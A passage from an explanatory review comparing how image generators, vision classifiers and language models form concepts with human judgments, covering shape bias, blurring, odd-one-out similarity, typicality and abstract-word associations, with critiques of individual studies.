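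Jaini and colleagues also tested the generators on four pictures in which people see two things or see a face that isn't there. They asked the generators to reconstruct the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, once as "an image of a duck" and once as "an image of a rabbit". The duck came out facing left and the rabbit facing right, as people see them. With a photograph of a rock, the generators put the face where people see one. The duck-rabbit result shows that the generators can fit either animal to the same lines, which takes some knowledge of how ducks and rabbits are built. Jaini and colleagues take the reconstructions as a sign that the generators understand the illusions, but that seems too strong for four pictures and no measurements, especially since the prompts told the generators what to find.

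### What blurring does to a classifier

Imagen first makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which further networks then enlarge. Clark and Jaini found that the enlarging networks classify poorly because they follow the small picture and hardly respond to the caption. Clark and Jaini, and also Jaini and colleagues, therefore used only the first network, so they had to shrink every test picture to that size, while CLIP received pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

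Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, argue that this step explains Imagen's resemblance to people. Shrinking acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual changes in brightness, such as the outline of a cat, and removes rapid ones, such as the texture of its fur. To test this explanation, they filtered the test pictures for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, without retraining it. In one condition they shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again, and in another they blurred it. They also had a program search for the filter that made OpenCLIP's errors most like people's.

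| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on unusual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Shrinking the pictures closed about four fifths of the gap in shape bias between OpenCLIP and Imagen. It also raised OpenCLIP's error consistency well above Imagen's, and blurring halved the remaining gap between Imagen and people. The learned filter was a low-pass filter too, though its score may be slightly inflated because Wolff and colleagues tested it on the pictures they had used to find it. Filtering also made almost all the other classifiers they tried more human-like. A ResNet-101 given blurred pictures reached a shape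 bias of 80 per cent, slightly more than Jaini and colleagues got by training a similar network on noise.

So a model doesn't need to be generative to make human-like errors. Imagen's score may also be due to shrinking the pictures, but this is less certain because nobody could test it on full-size ones. The explanation is also harder to apply to the other generators. Jaini and colleagues gave Parti pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and Stable Diffusion 512 by 512, and both still had a shape bias above 90 per cent. Stable Diffusion compresses its pictures before working on them, which might have a similar effect, but the experiments with OpenCLIP don't show this.

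Wolff and colleagues suggest that blurring works because it removes detail that the people in the laboratory barely saw. Each picture appeared for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly for people to be very sensitive to fine detail, and the eye's optics also blur what reaches the retina. When Wolff and colleagues filtered the pictures according to measurements of human sensitivity at that duration, OpenCLIP's error consistency was 0.365, nearly the same as with the best blur. If they are right, people and classifiers differed partly because the classifiers could use this detail. With more time, people might use texture more, but they would also make fewer mistakes and start moving their eyes, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

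Error consistency is an imperfect measure of progress because as classifiers become more accurate than people, their scores have to fall at some point, even if their categories stay the same. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible score on this benchmark is 0.674, which is above the agreement among people because a model can take a middle position between individuals who disagree. A model with that score would be right only 67 per cent of the time. A model that was always right would share no errors with anyone and would score 0.

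### One network between classifying and generating

Imagen and CLIP differ in design, size and training data as well as in what they learned to do. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, isolate the effect of the objective with joint energy-based models, in which a single network does both jobs. For a picture $x$, the network gives each label $y$ a score $f(x)[y]$. An ordinary classifier turns the scores into probabilities for the labels. A joint energy-based model also uses their total to estimate how probable the picture itself is:

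$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)[y']}}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_{y} e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to 1. Suppose there are only two labels and a photograph scores 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is then 0.88. A second photograph with scores of 5 and 3 has the same 0.88 probability of being a cat, but the model assigns the photograph 7.4 times the probability of the first. Classification depends only on the differences between scores, so their overall level can be used for generating pictures.

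Training maximizes a mixture of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D + \alpha\, \frac{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_D \rVert}{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_G \rVert}\, \mathcal{L}_G$$

$\mathcal{L}_D$ rewards correct labels, and $\mathcal{L}_G$ rewards giving real pictures a high probability. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ is 0 for pure classification and 1 for pure generation. The fraction compares how strongly the two terms affect the network's weights. If the generative term's effect is 100 times as large, the fraction is 0.01 and makes the two effects equal, so that $\alpha = 0.3$ means 30 per cent generation. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained models at 11 settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and compared them with people in six ways.

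| What people did | Best $\alpha$ | How well the best mixture did |
|---|---|---|
| Judged which distorted patch looked more like the original, and whether they noticed a distortion | 0.6 | Highest score on the first task; 57.5% on the second, against 58.4% for the best ordinary network |
| Rated how glossy surfaces looked | 0.5 | Closer to the ratings than either network from an earlier study |
| Labelled small pictures, sometimes disagreeing | 0.8 | Closest of the 11 settings to the spread of human labels |
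| Named unusual pictures | 0.5–0.6 | More human-like errors than at either end of the scale, but less so than Imagen and Stable Diffusion |
| Named cue-conflict pictures | 0.5–0.6 | Shape bias close to 0.7 at best, against 0.96 for people |
| Marked the regions that helped them recognise an object | 0.3 | Best match with the marked regions |

The gloss result corrects the conclusion of an earlier study, in which a generative network predicted people's ratings better than a classifier did. The two networks in that study had different designs. With the design held constant, the pure classifier did better than the pure generator, and a mixture did better than both.

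Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that the best match never lies at either end of the scale. At the generative end, this is partly an artefact. Training at $\alpha = 1$ uses no labels, so nothing connects any particular score with cats. They report in an appendix that this model's classification layer was never trained and has random values. They call its shape-bias scores unreliable and omit them from one analysis, but still include the model in their claim about all six comparisons. A network that assigns labels at random will fail any test that requires naming, however well it represents cats internally. The test with unusual pictures has the same problem, and the one with disagreeing labels probably does too.

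The gloss ratings are a fairer test because the researchers fitted a separate simple classifier to the internal activity of every model, including the purely generative one. For the distorted patches they compared internal activity directly, so that test needs no labels either. The purely generative model could have done best on both tests, but a mixture did better.

In the cue-conflict test, shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$, so more generation was better for shape alone, at least as far as Chang Ortega and colleagues could measure it. The best overall match to people was at an intermediate $\alpha$, apparently because they also count how close the models' accuracy is to people's. They also let the models alter cue-conflict pictures in small steps to make them more probable. This strengthened the preference for shape at $\alpha = 0.3$ and above but made almost no difference to the pure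 classifier.

Since all these models received pictures of the same resolution, shrinking the pictures can't explain the trend. Learning to generate images seems to make a network rely more on shape. But the effect here was modest compared with that of filtering, which raised OpenCLIP's shape bias from 0.60 to above 0.90 without any training.

### Similar errors, different reasons

Blurring the test pictures raised OpenCLIP's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37 without changing its weights or whatever concepts it has. Imagen's lead of 0.03 over CLIP therefore can't show that Imagen's concepts are closer to ours. Shared errors are still more informative than shared correct answers, because almost any method can name an easy photograph correctly. They suggest that a model depends on information that people also depend on, but they don't show how the model uses it.

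*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier made from Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP on photographs from 20 categories. Giving the background a conflicting texture, while leaving the object unchanged, reduced Stable Diffusion's accuracy from 91 to 72 per cent and OpenCLIP's from 98 to 90. An earlier version of Stable Diffusion had followed shape in 93 per cent of cue-conflict decisions, in which an object's shape and texture suggest different categories, but preferring shape to texture does not rule out relying heavily on the background.

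Some of this comes from the scoring method, which adds up the error over the whole picture, so large areas count for more than small ones whatever they show. Fathi and colleagues gave the classifier scenes with several objects and two captions, one of them wrong about a single object. It picked the right caption 95 per cent of the time when the wrong one misdescribed the largest object and 59 per cent when it misdescribed a smaller one. OpenCLIP scored nearly 100 per cent and 77 per cent. The image generator may represent a small object well and still pick the wrong caption, because the object adds little to the total error.

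Jaini and colleagues found a more extreme case in Muse, a generator that reconstructed the duck and the rabbit as people see them. When they used it as a classifier, its accuracy was close to chance even on undistorted photographs. If Muse couldn't produce a convincing picture for a label, it left the original almost unchanged, so the wrong label had the smallest error. Low accuracy on this kind of test is therefore poor evidence that a generator lacks a concept.

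The benchmark of unusual pictures also requires only one name per picture, so it doesn't detect when a model matches a property to the wrong object. Fathi and colleagues showed the classifiers pairs of fruit or vegetables, such as a carrot next to an aubergine, with captions like "an orange carrot and another object" and "a purple carrot and another object". A person would choose between these captions by looking at the carrot, but Stable Diffusion chose the right colour only 21 per cent of the time and the other object's colour 64 per cent of the time. OpenCLIP was worse, at 11 and 87 per cent. When the objects had unusual colours, each model was right about 62 per cent of the time. Fathi and colleagues explain that "carrot" already implies orange, so a caption with "purple" helps the model account for the aubergine.

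## Judging which objects are alike

A classifier could name lizards, dogs and lettuces correctly without treating a lizard as more like a dog than like a lettuce. Psychologists study these similarities with the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The task has no correct answer, and nobody tells the participant what kind of likeness to look for.

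### Three pictures at a time

Many comparisons between people and models use answers to this task from THINGS, a database that Martin Hebart and colleagues built around 1,854 objects with ordinary English names. The collection contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, according to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023).

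To get a comparable answer from a network, researchers show it each picture and record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers $x$. They then calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of pictures:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert\, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two pictures with the highest similarity form a pair, and the third is the network's odd one out.

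Suppose a layer has only two units, one active for animals and one for green surfaces. A dog produces (1, 0), a lizard (1, 2) and a lettuce (0, 2). The cosine similarity is 0.89 for lizard and lettuce, 0.45 for lizard and dog, and 0 for dog and lettuce. By this measure the dog is the odd one out, although most people would probably pick the lettuce.

Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of human answers that the network's choices match. Guessing gives 33.3 per cent, and the highest possible score is well below 100 because people disagree. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) contrasts an easy set (cat, dog, candelabra) with an ambiguous one (knife, table, candelabra). A network gives the same answer to a set every time, so if 15 out of 25 people pick the table, it can match at most 60 per cent of their answers. Hebart and colleagues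 collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 sets and put the highest possible score at 67.2 per cent. A score of 50 per cent is about halfway between guessing and that maximum.

### Stable Diffusion's representations

In *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) applied this test to three versions of Stable Diffusion. They added noise to each THINGS picture, ran the denoising network on it, and recorded the activity after every block of layers, averaged over all positions in the picture. The best block scored 45.5 per cent in Stable Diffusion Turbo, 45.3 in version 1.5 and 43.3 in version 2.1. These scores are roughly a third of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

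The denoising network condenses the picture into coarser and coarser grids, down to a bottleneck, and then expands it again. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the second block of the expanding half matched people's similarity judgments best, although earlier work on simpler diffusion models had suggested that the bottleneck carries the most meaning. Most of the properties people use to compare objects were also easiest to recover from this second block, but colours were easier to recover nearer the network's input or output.

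Noise made little difference until it reached about 30 per cent of the full schedule, after which the match got worse. When Linhardt and colleagues also gave the network a caption naming the object, the scores stayed fairly stable at all noise levels and sometimes rose at the highest ones. But at those levels the caption is almost the only information the network has, so the score mostly reflects how the words relate to one another.

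Stable Diffusion's scores without captions are at the lower end of the range for networks trained only on ImageNet, although it was trained on a far larger collection. AlexNet, an early classifier, scored 50.5 per cent. So a generator can classify pictures by shape about as often as people do, and still have representations that match human groupings of objects less closely than AlexNet's do.

### What raises the match in vision models

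The raw score can be misleading, as the results from the 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues show:

| Network | What it learned from | Raw accuracy | Accuracy after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Labelled pictures (ImageNet) | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| SimCLR | The same kind of pictures without labels | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | Pictures with captions | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | About three billion labelled pictures | 53.9% | 61.2% |

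The last column shows the results after researchers reweight and mix a network's units to fit human answers. In the lizard example, multiplying the animal unit by four changes the dog to (4, 0) and the lizard to (4, 2). The lizard's similarity is now 0.89 to the dog and only 0.45 to the lettuce, and the lettuce becomes the odd one out. The network already had the information needed for this answer but gave it too little weight.

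Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted the weights on answers about some objects and tested them on others, so the improvement isn't due to memorised answers. The same weights also improved the match with two other data sets, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. AlexNet looks more human-like than CLIP before fitting, but CLIP is almost seven points ahead afterwards.

Psychological research gives reasons to allow such reweighting. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Amos Tversky's objection that similarity can't be a distance, because people's judgments depend on context and can change with the order of the two things being compared. It also cites Robert Nosofsky's 1986 finding that distances can predict human judgments very well if the dimensions' weights depend on context. Raw cosine similarity has no such weights, so a low score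 doesn't show that a network lacks human categories.

Fitting also helped Stable Diffusion, but it still scored only slightly above networks trained on much less data, and below models like CLIP. Linhardt and colleagues suggest the relevant information may be stored in a form that a linear fit can't extract. Neither measure gives any sign that learning to generate pictures makes a model's similarity judgments especially human-like.

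Making a vision model bigger or better at naming pictures doesn't reliably bring its similarity judgments closer to people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people. The task's format doesn't explain this, because accuracy on similar sets of three with predefined categories did correlate with ImageNet accuracy (0.70). The training objective mattered more, as ResNet-50 networks scored from 45.8 to 52.8 per cent depending on the objective.

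The training data mattered too, especially after fitting. Models trained on captioned pictures or very large labelled collections scored about 60 to 61.5 per cent. But scores changed little as the number of captioned pictures rose from 400 million to 6.6 billion, so the researchers doubt that more data would close the gap. The networks also represented food and animals well but sports equipment and royal objects poorly.

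Properties that many models share also seem closer to human ones. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* split the representations of 162 vision models into separate dimensions. The half of each model's dimensions that recurred most in other models predicted 42 per cent of human choices, compared with 37 per cent for the other half. This fits the evidence that models agree on coarse groupings, though 42 per cent is much closer to guessing than to the ceiling.

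### Asking a model to choose

Researchers can also ask a model that answers in words to pick the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Changde Du and 12 co-authors did this with two models, using the THINGS objects. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which works only with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts pictures.

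To find out what the choices depended on, the researchers used a method that gives every object a list of numbers, none of them negative and most of them zero. It adjusts the numbers until they predict the choices. The probability that someone treats objects $i$ and $j$ as the pair, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

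Suppose the numbers for "animal-related" and "green" are (1, 1) for a lizard, (2, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a lettuce. The dot products are 2 for lizard and dog, 1 for lizard and lettuce, and 0 for dog and lettuce. The formula predicts that 67 per cent of people pick the lettuce as the odd one out, 24 per cent the dog and 9 per cent the lizard. The method isn't given names for the dimensions, so researchers name each one afterwards by looking at which objects have high numbers on it.

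This produced 66 dimensions for the human answers. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives "red", "round" and "animal-related" as examples, so people evidently use both appearance and knowledge. Each model's choices also yielded 66 dimensions that people could interpret, including one for animals and one for fine-grained patterns. These were similar but not identical to the human dimensions. Xinhua (2025) reports that multimodal models matched human choices better than the other models did.

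The models' dimensions also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond selectively to certain categories, such as faces and places. This is not entirely independent evidence that the models' dimensions resemble human ones. Neuroscientists already use the human dimensions to predict brain responses to pictures, so a model that reproduces those dimensions should predict some of the same responses.

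Both of Du's models are now several generations old, but later models give similar results. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* used ratings of pairs instead of sets of three. The patterns of similarity from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human one closely but not perfectly. Several small open models, including versions of Llama-3 and Phi-4, did better than the much larger GPT-3.5. The match was best when the models relied mainly on text, so these results didn't depend on images. The models had trouble reproducing how much people differ from one another.

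Such tests are also becoming easier to run. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 judgments from each of 77 language models about a subset of the THINGS objects. In a check against all 1,854 objects, using the subset made a negligible difference to how human-like the models appeared.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Comparing a model's representations of objects and asking it for a judgment are different tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The cosine applies a fixed rule to one layer, chosen by the researcher, and counts all of that layer's activity, whether or not the model would use it to compare objects. When answering a question, the model can use all its layers and select what is relevant to the three objects. It can take into account that a knife and a candelabra both belong on a dining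 table, even if their representations are far apart.

But an answer can also look human for reasons that have little to do with how the model organises objects. People write a great deal about which things belong together, and a language model may reproduce what they would say. A human-like choice therefore shows that the model can apply a human grouping when asked to compare objects, but not that it uses this grouping for anything else.

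In language models, the two tests seem to agree fairly well. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that the internal representations language models form when they infer a concept from its context predicted human similarity judgments and corresponded to patterns of brain activity. The human-like groupings are therefore present in the models' internal representations as well as in what they write.

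Image generators offer less to compare. Stable Diffusion can't answer a question about three pictures, so its poor result comes entirely from analyzing its representations, while the chatbots' high scores come from asking them questions. Treating the two results as measures of the same ability would be unfair to the image generator.

### Training a model on human judgments

A model can also match people because researchers trained it to. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues first fitted a large vision model, the "teacher", to the THINGS answers. It reached 61.7 per cent on test data. They then used it to generate artificial judgments about ImageNet pictures, and retrained other vision models on these judgments. All the retrained models matched people better on THINGS, with relative gains between 21 and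 74 per cent.

To see where the models had differed from people, the researchers collected new human judgments on three kinds of comparison and called them Levels. The table gives the range across models and how well people agreed with one another.

| Comparison | Before retraining | After retraining | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
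| Across the boundary of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models can score higher than people because each score measures agreement with the most common human answer, which an individual often doesn't give.

Before retraining, many of the models were good at picking out which of three pictures belonged to a different category, but much worse at relating different categories to each other. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and retraining moved the lizards closer to other animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers prompted directly, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models before retraining, but did clearly worse than the retrained ones. Its training on large amounts of images and text had not been enough to make its judgments match people's.

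Retraining also strengthened the correlation between the models' uncertainty and the time people took to compare very different categories, from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. When the models had to learn new categories from one example each, retraining improved their accuracy in 32 of 40 cases.

So human-like similarity can be worth having, but a high score on this test doesn't show that a model arrived at it unaided. Fitting a model to human answers can also make it lose other knowledge. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that when they simply fitted CLIP to the THINGS answers, only 12 per cent of ImageNet pictures kept the same nearest neighbour. With a method designed to protect such local relations, 76 per cent did. Sets of three random objects mostly test broad categories, such as animals or vehicles, so fitting a model to them does little to keep one tabby cat next to another.

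### Eight classes instead of a thousand

If the test mostly concerns broad categories, a network might do well by learning only those. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks of the same design on the same ImageNet pictures, labelled with either the usual 1,000 classes or between 2 and 64 broad ones.

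The broad classes came from an existing network, usually CLIP or AlexNet. Mehta and Bonner found the direction in which the network's representations of the pictures varied most and divided the pictures at the median. With CLIP, this first split roughly separated natural objects from manufactured ones. Two more splits, along the directions with the next most variation, gave eight classes. They then trained a new network from scratch to sort pictures into these classes.

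Mehta and Bonner ranked all pairs of THINGS objects by similarity, once according to the network and once according to the 66 human dimensions. They measured how well each network matched people by the correlation between the two rankings, rather than by odd-one-out accuracy. The network with eight classes from CLIP matched people better than the one with 1,000 classes, and it did so for 82 per cent of the objects. It also scored higher than every large pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP, though they didn't test whether that lead was statistically significant. Even networks that learned broad classes from 10,000 pictures, about 1 per cent of the training set, did better than the network that learned 1,000 classes from the whole set.

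The labels reflect human influence, since CLIP learned from captions and AlexNet from human categories. Three bits per picture is very little information, but choosing those bits takes knowledge. Classes based on raw pixels led to networks that resembled activity in higher visual areas of the brain less than an untrained network did. Classes defined by hand worked well. Mehta and Bonner divided objects into natural and artificial, small and large, and indoor and outdoor, and the resulting eight classes again beat the standard 1,000. With categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, it took at least ten classes to beat the standard set.

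None of these networks generates pictures, so a model doesn't have to be generative to judge similarity as people do. Mehta and Bonner didn't vary how much a network learned to generate, so their result doesn't show whether generation could help. Their result does make a good match on THINGS weaker evidence of detailed human concepts, because the network with eight classes never had to learn to tell two breeds of dog apart.

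## Word meanings, typical examples and abstract ideas

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but a network that only has to sort pictures into broad classes can treat them as equally good examples. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how typical various things were of a category, and found that categories are graded in this way. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash. Rosch's prototype theory holds that a category is organised around its typical members, not around a list of features that all members share. A rival account, exemplar theory, holds that people compare new things with individual examples they remember. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg showed that membership itself can be a matter of degree, so some things are neither clearly in nor clearly out of a category.

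Typicality is therefore a stricter test of a model than category membership. A model could classify every bird correctly and still not represent robins as more typical birds than penguins.

### Membership and typicality in language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, ran both tests on more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. They digitised the ratings from two of Rosch's studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the tests required access to the models' internal representations.

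To test category membership, the researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured how well an item's cluster predicts its human category, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.55, using each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that learns to fill in missing words, scored 0.60, as well as or better than generative models 100 times its size.

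The scores at the input layer, where the numbers representing a word don't yet depend on context, are harder to interpret. The main text gives an average of about 0.45, but in an appendix table that lists each data set separately, no score is above 0.29 and many of the generative models score below 0.05. The claim of broad agreement therefore depends mostly on the best layers. Picking the best layer also favors deep models, a bias Gröger and colleagues identified.

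To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". They then correlated the resulting ranking with the human one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Input layer of | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
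|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text network | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single list of numbers, did better than every large generative model. The layers best at separating the categories were mostly worse at typicality. For example, BERT's correlation on Rosch's smaller data set fell from 0.38 to −0.12.

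According to the captions of the results tables, higher human scores mean that an item is *less* typical, which would make a positive correlation a sign of disagreement. Shani and colleagues treat a positive correlation as agreement throughout the text, so the captions are probably wrong, but the discrepancy makes the exact figures less trustworthy.

The low correlations also don't show that the models lack information about typicality, since raw cosine similarity can miss information that reweighting the units recovers, as it did in vision models. The input layer of a large generative model is a poor place to look for this information, because the model has not yet done any processing. Word2Vec, by contrast, has only a single list of numbers for each word.

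Tests of what models do with words gave somewhat better results. Kanishka Misra, Allyson Ettinger and Julia Rayz found in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) that typicality moderately influenced how models judged simple statements about categories and inferences from one member of a category to others. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which only the item in a sentence changed. In nearly all categories, the models gave the category's name a higher probability when the item was more typical. Typicality affected the models' uncertainty less consistently. As items became less typical, models that fill in blanks became less certain, while models that predict the next word became more certain.

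Newer models still differ from people about which events are typical. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), people and 28 configurations of language models judged whether events were typical in their context. GPT-5.4 came closest to people's judgments, but only when it reasoned before answering. Its agreement with people was then 0.43 for typical events and 0.51 for atypical ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. No other configuration scored above 0.4 on both. The study tested everyday knowledge rather than categories like "bird", so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 rates robins as more typical birds than penguins.

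### The trade-off between compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues also have an explanation for the difference. The word "bird" compresses information about thousands of species, which saves effort but loses detail. They argue that language models compress more aggressively than people do and lose shades of meaning as a result. To measure this, they score a way of grouping items $X$ into clusters $C$:

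$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{e_i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c \rVert^2$$

The first term is the complexity, the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. If $p_c$ is the share of the items that fall into cluster $c$, the complexity equals

$$\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 \frac{1}{p_c}.$$

The second term, the distortion, is the squared distance between each item's representation $e_i$ and the centre $\bar{e}_c$ of its cluster, averaged over all $|X|$ items. The weight $\beta$, which was 1 in the main comparison, sets how much distortion counts relative to complexity. A lower total is supposed to mean a better balance.

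Suppose a model places four words on a line, with "robin" at 0, "sparrow" at 1, "chair" at 10 and "table" at 11. Grouping the birds together and the furniture together takes 1 bit. Every word is then 0.5 from the centre of its cluster, so the distortion, which is the mean squared distance, is 0.25 and the total is 1.25. Four separate clusters have no distortion but need 2 bits, for a total of 2. A single cluster needs no bits but has a distortion of 25.25, so separating birds from furniture gives the lowest total of the three.

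The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues infer that models tend towards statistical efficiency, while human concepts are richer in a way that seems wasteful but makes them more flexible.

This comparison favours the models. The distortion depends on positions in a representation, which people's ratings don't supply, and k-means is designed to reduce this kind of distortion. If the model in the example had placed "penguin" at 9, near the furniture, k-means would group it with the furniture and get a low distortion score, while people would still call it a bird and their grouping would get a high score. The result may show only that human categories don't fit the models' distances perfectly, which the membership test had already shown.

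Human categories look more efficient in research on colour words. *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) starts from evidence that the categories of human languages are close to the best possible compromise between simplicity and accuracy. Accuracy here isn't measured by the spread of points in a model, so this evidence doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that human categories are inefficient in general.

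Imel and Zaslavsky also had models learn made-up colour vocabularies and pass them on repeatedly. Their abstract, *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, reports that random vocabularies became more efficient, as they do when people pass them on. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of vocabularies found among people, while other models ended up with very simple ones.

Shani and colleagues found no clear relation between their score and general ability either. Across 13 models, its correlation with a standard knowledge test was −0.20, which could easily be chance in such a small sample. In *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, Conklin and colleagues (2026) used another measure of compression that did predict performance on many benchmarks. How a model compresses may therefore matter for what it can do, even if Shani and colleagues' score doesn't capture it.

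The latest version of Shani and colleagues' paper tests whether training data explain the advantage of models like BERT. In a comparison of a few model families with matched data, the models that encode whole passages still do better than those that predict the next word. That finding seems better supported than the theory about compression, and it does not support the idea that learning to generate text is an especially good way to acquire human-like categories.

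### What comes to mind for an abstract word

Birds and furniture can be seen and touched, unlike justice or theory. According to theories of grounded cognition, people understand such abstract words through experience. "Art" might bring to mind a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two psychological experiments on 21 language models to test whether they make similar connections.

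In the first experiment, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, following the same instructions people had received. Each model did this ten times. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: sensorimotor, internal states and emotions, social, and verbal associations. This gave each noun a profile, such as 50 per cent sensorimotor and 25 per cent social. The second experiment used 236 abstract words, 119 concrete words and a different set of four categories.

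Models gave far more verbal associations than people did and far fewer properties about emotions and internal states. Their overall shares of sensorimotor and social properties were closer to the human ones, but these averages hide differences between words. If people mention the senses often for "art" and rarely for "theory", a model that does the reverse would still match the human average. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore correlated the model and human profiles across words, separately for each kind of property, and averaged the results.

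| | Abstract words, first experiment | Abstract words, second experiment | Concrete words, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (ceiling) | 0.97 | 0.91 | Above 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

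The best score in the first experiment was about 0.37. Larger or generally stronger models weren't reliably closer to people. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the version with 27 billion in both experiments. The ranking also changed between the experiments. Llama 3.1 70B came first in one and eleventh in the other, so small differences between models probably mean little.

On abstract words, the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI correlated much more strongly with one another than with people. On concrete words, their correlations with one another and with people were in a similar range. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap between models and people is specific to abstract concepts. The gap is certainly larger for abstract words, but even on concrete words the best model's correlation with people was only 0.53.

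Two of the obvious objections to the method don't explain much of the gap. The first is that a model sorted the answers in the first experiment, and it agreed with an expert on only 67 per cent of a test set, compared with the 77 per cent that two human coders reached in the original study. But when the researchers sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01. The second is that the first list of nouns was translated from German, which could have shifted some meanings, but the second experiment used different words and gave a similar result.

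The ceiling of 0.97 is hard to reach, though, because it comes from comparing the averages of two panels of people. Ten lists from one model are more like ten lists from one person, who might also fall well short of it. This could explain part of the gap between models and people, but not why models from different companies resemble one another. Chlapanis and colleagues think the models' shared reliance on verbal associations comes from learning to predict words from other words. The experiments can't rule out that later training as chatbots also gave the models a common way of answering such questions.

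### The same dimensions, when the question names them

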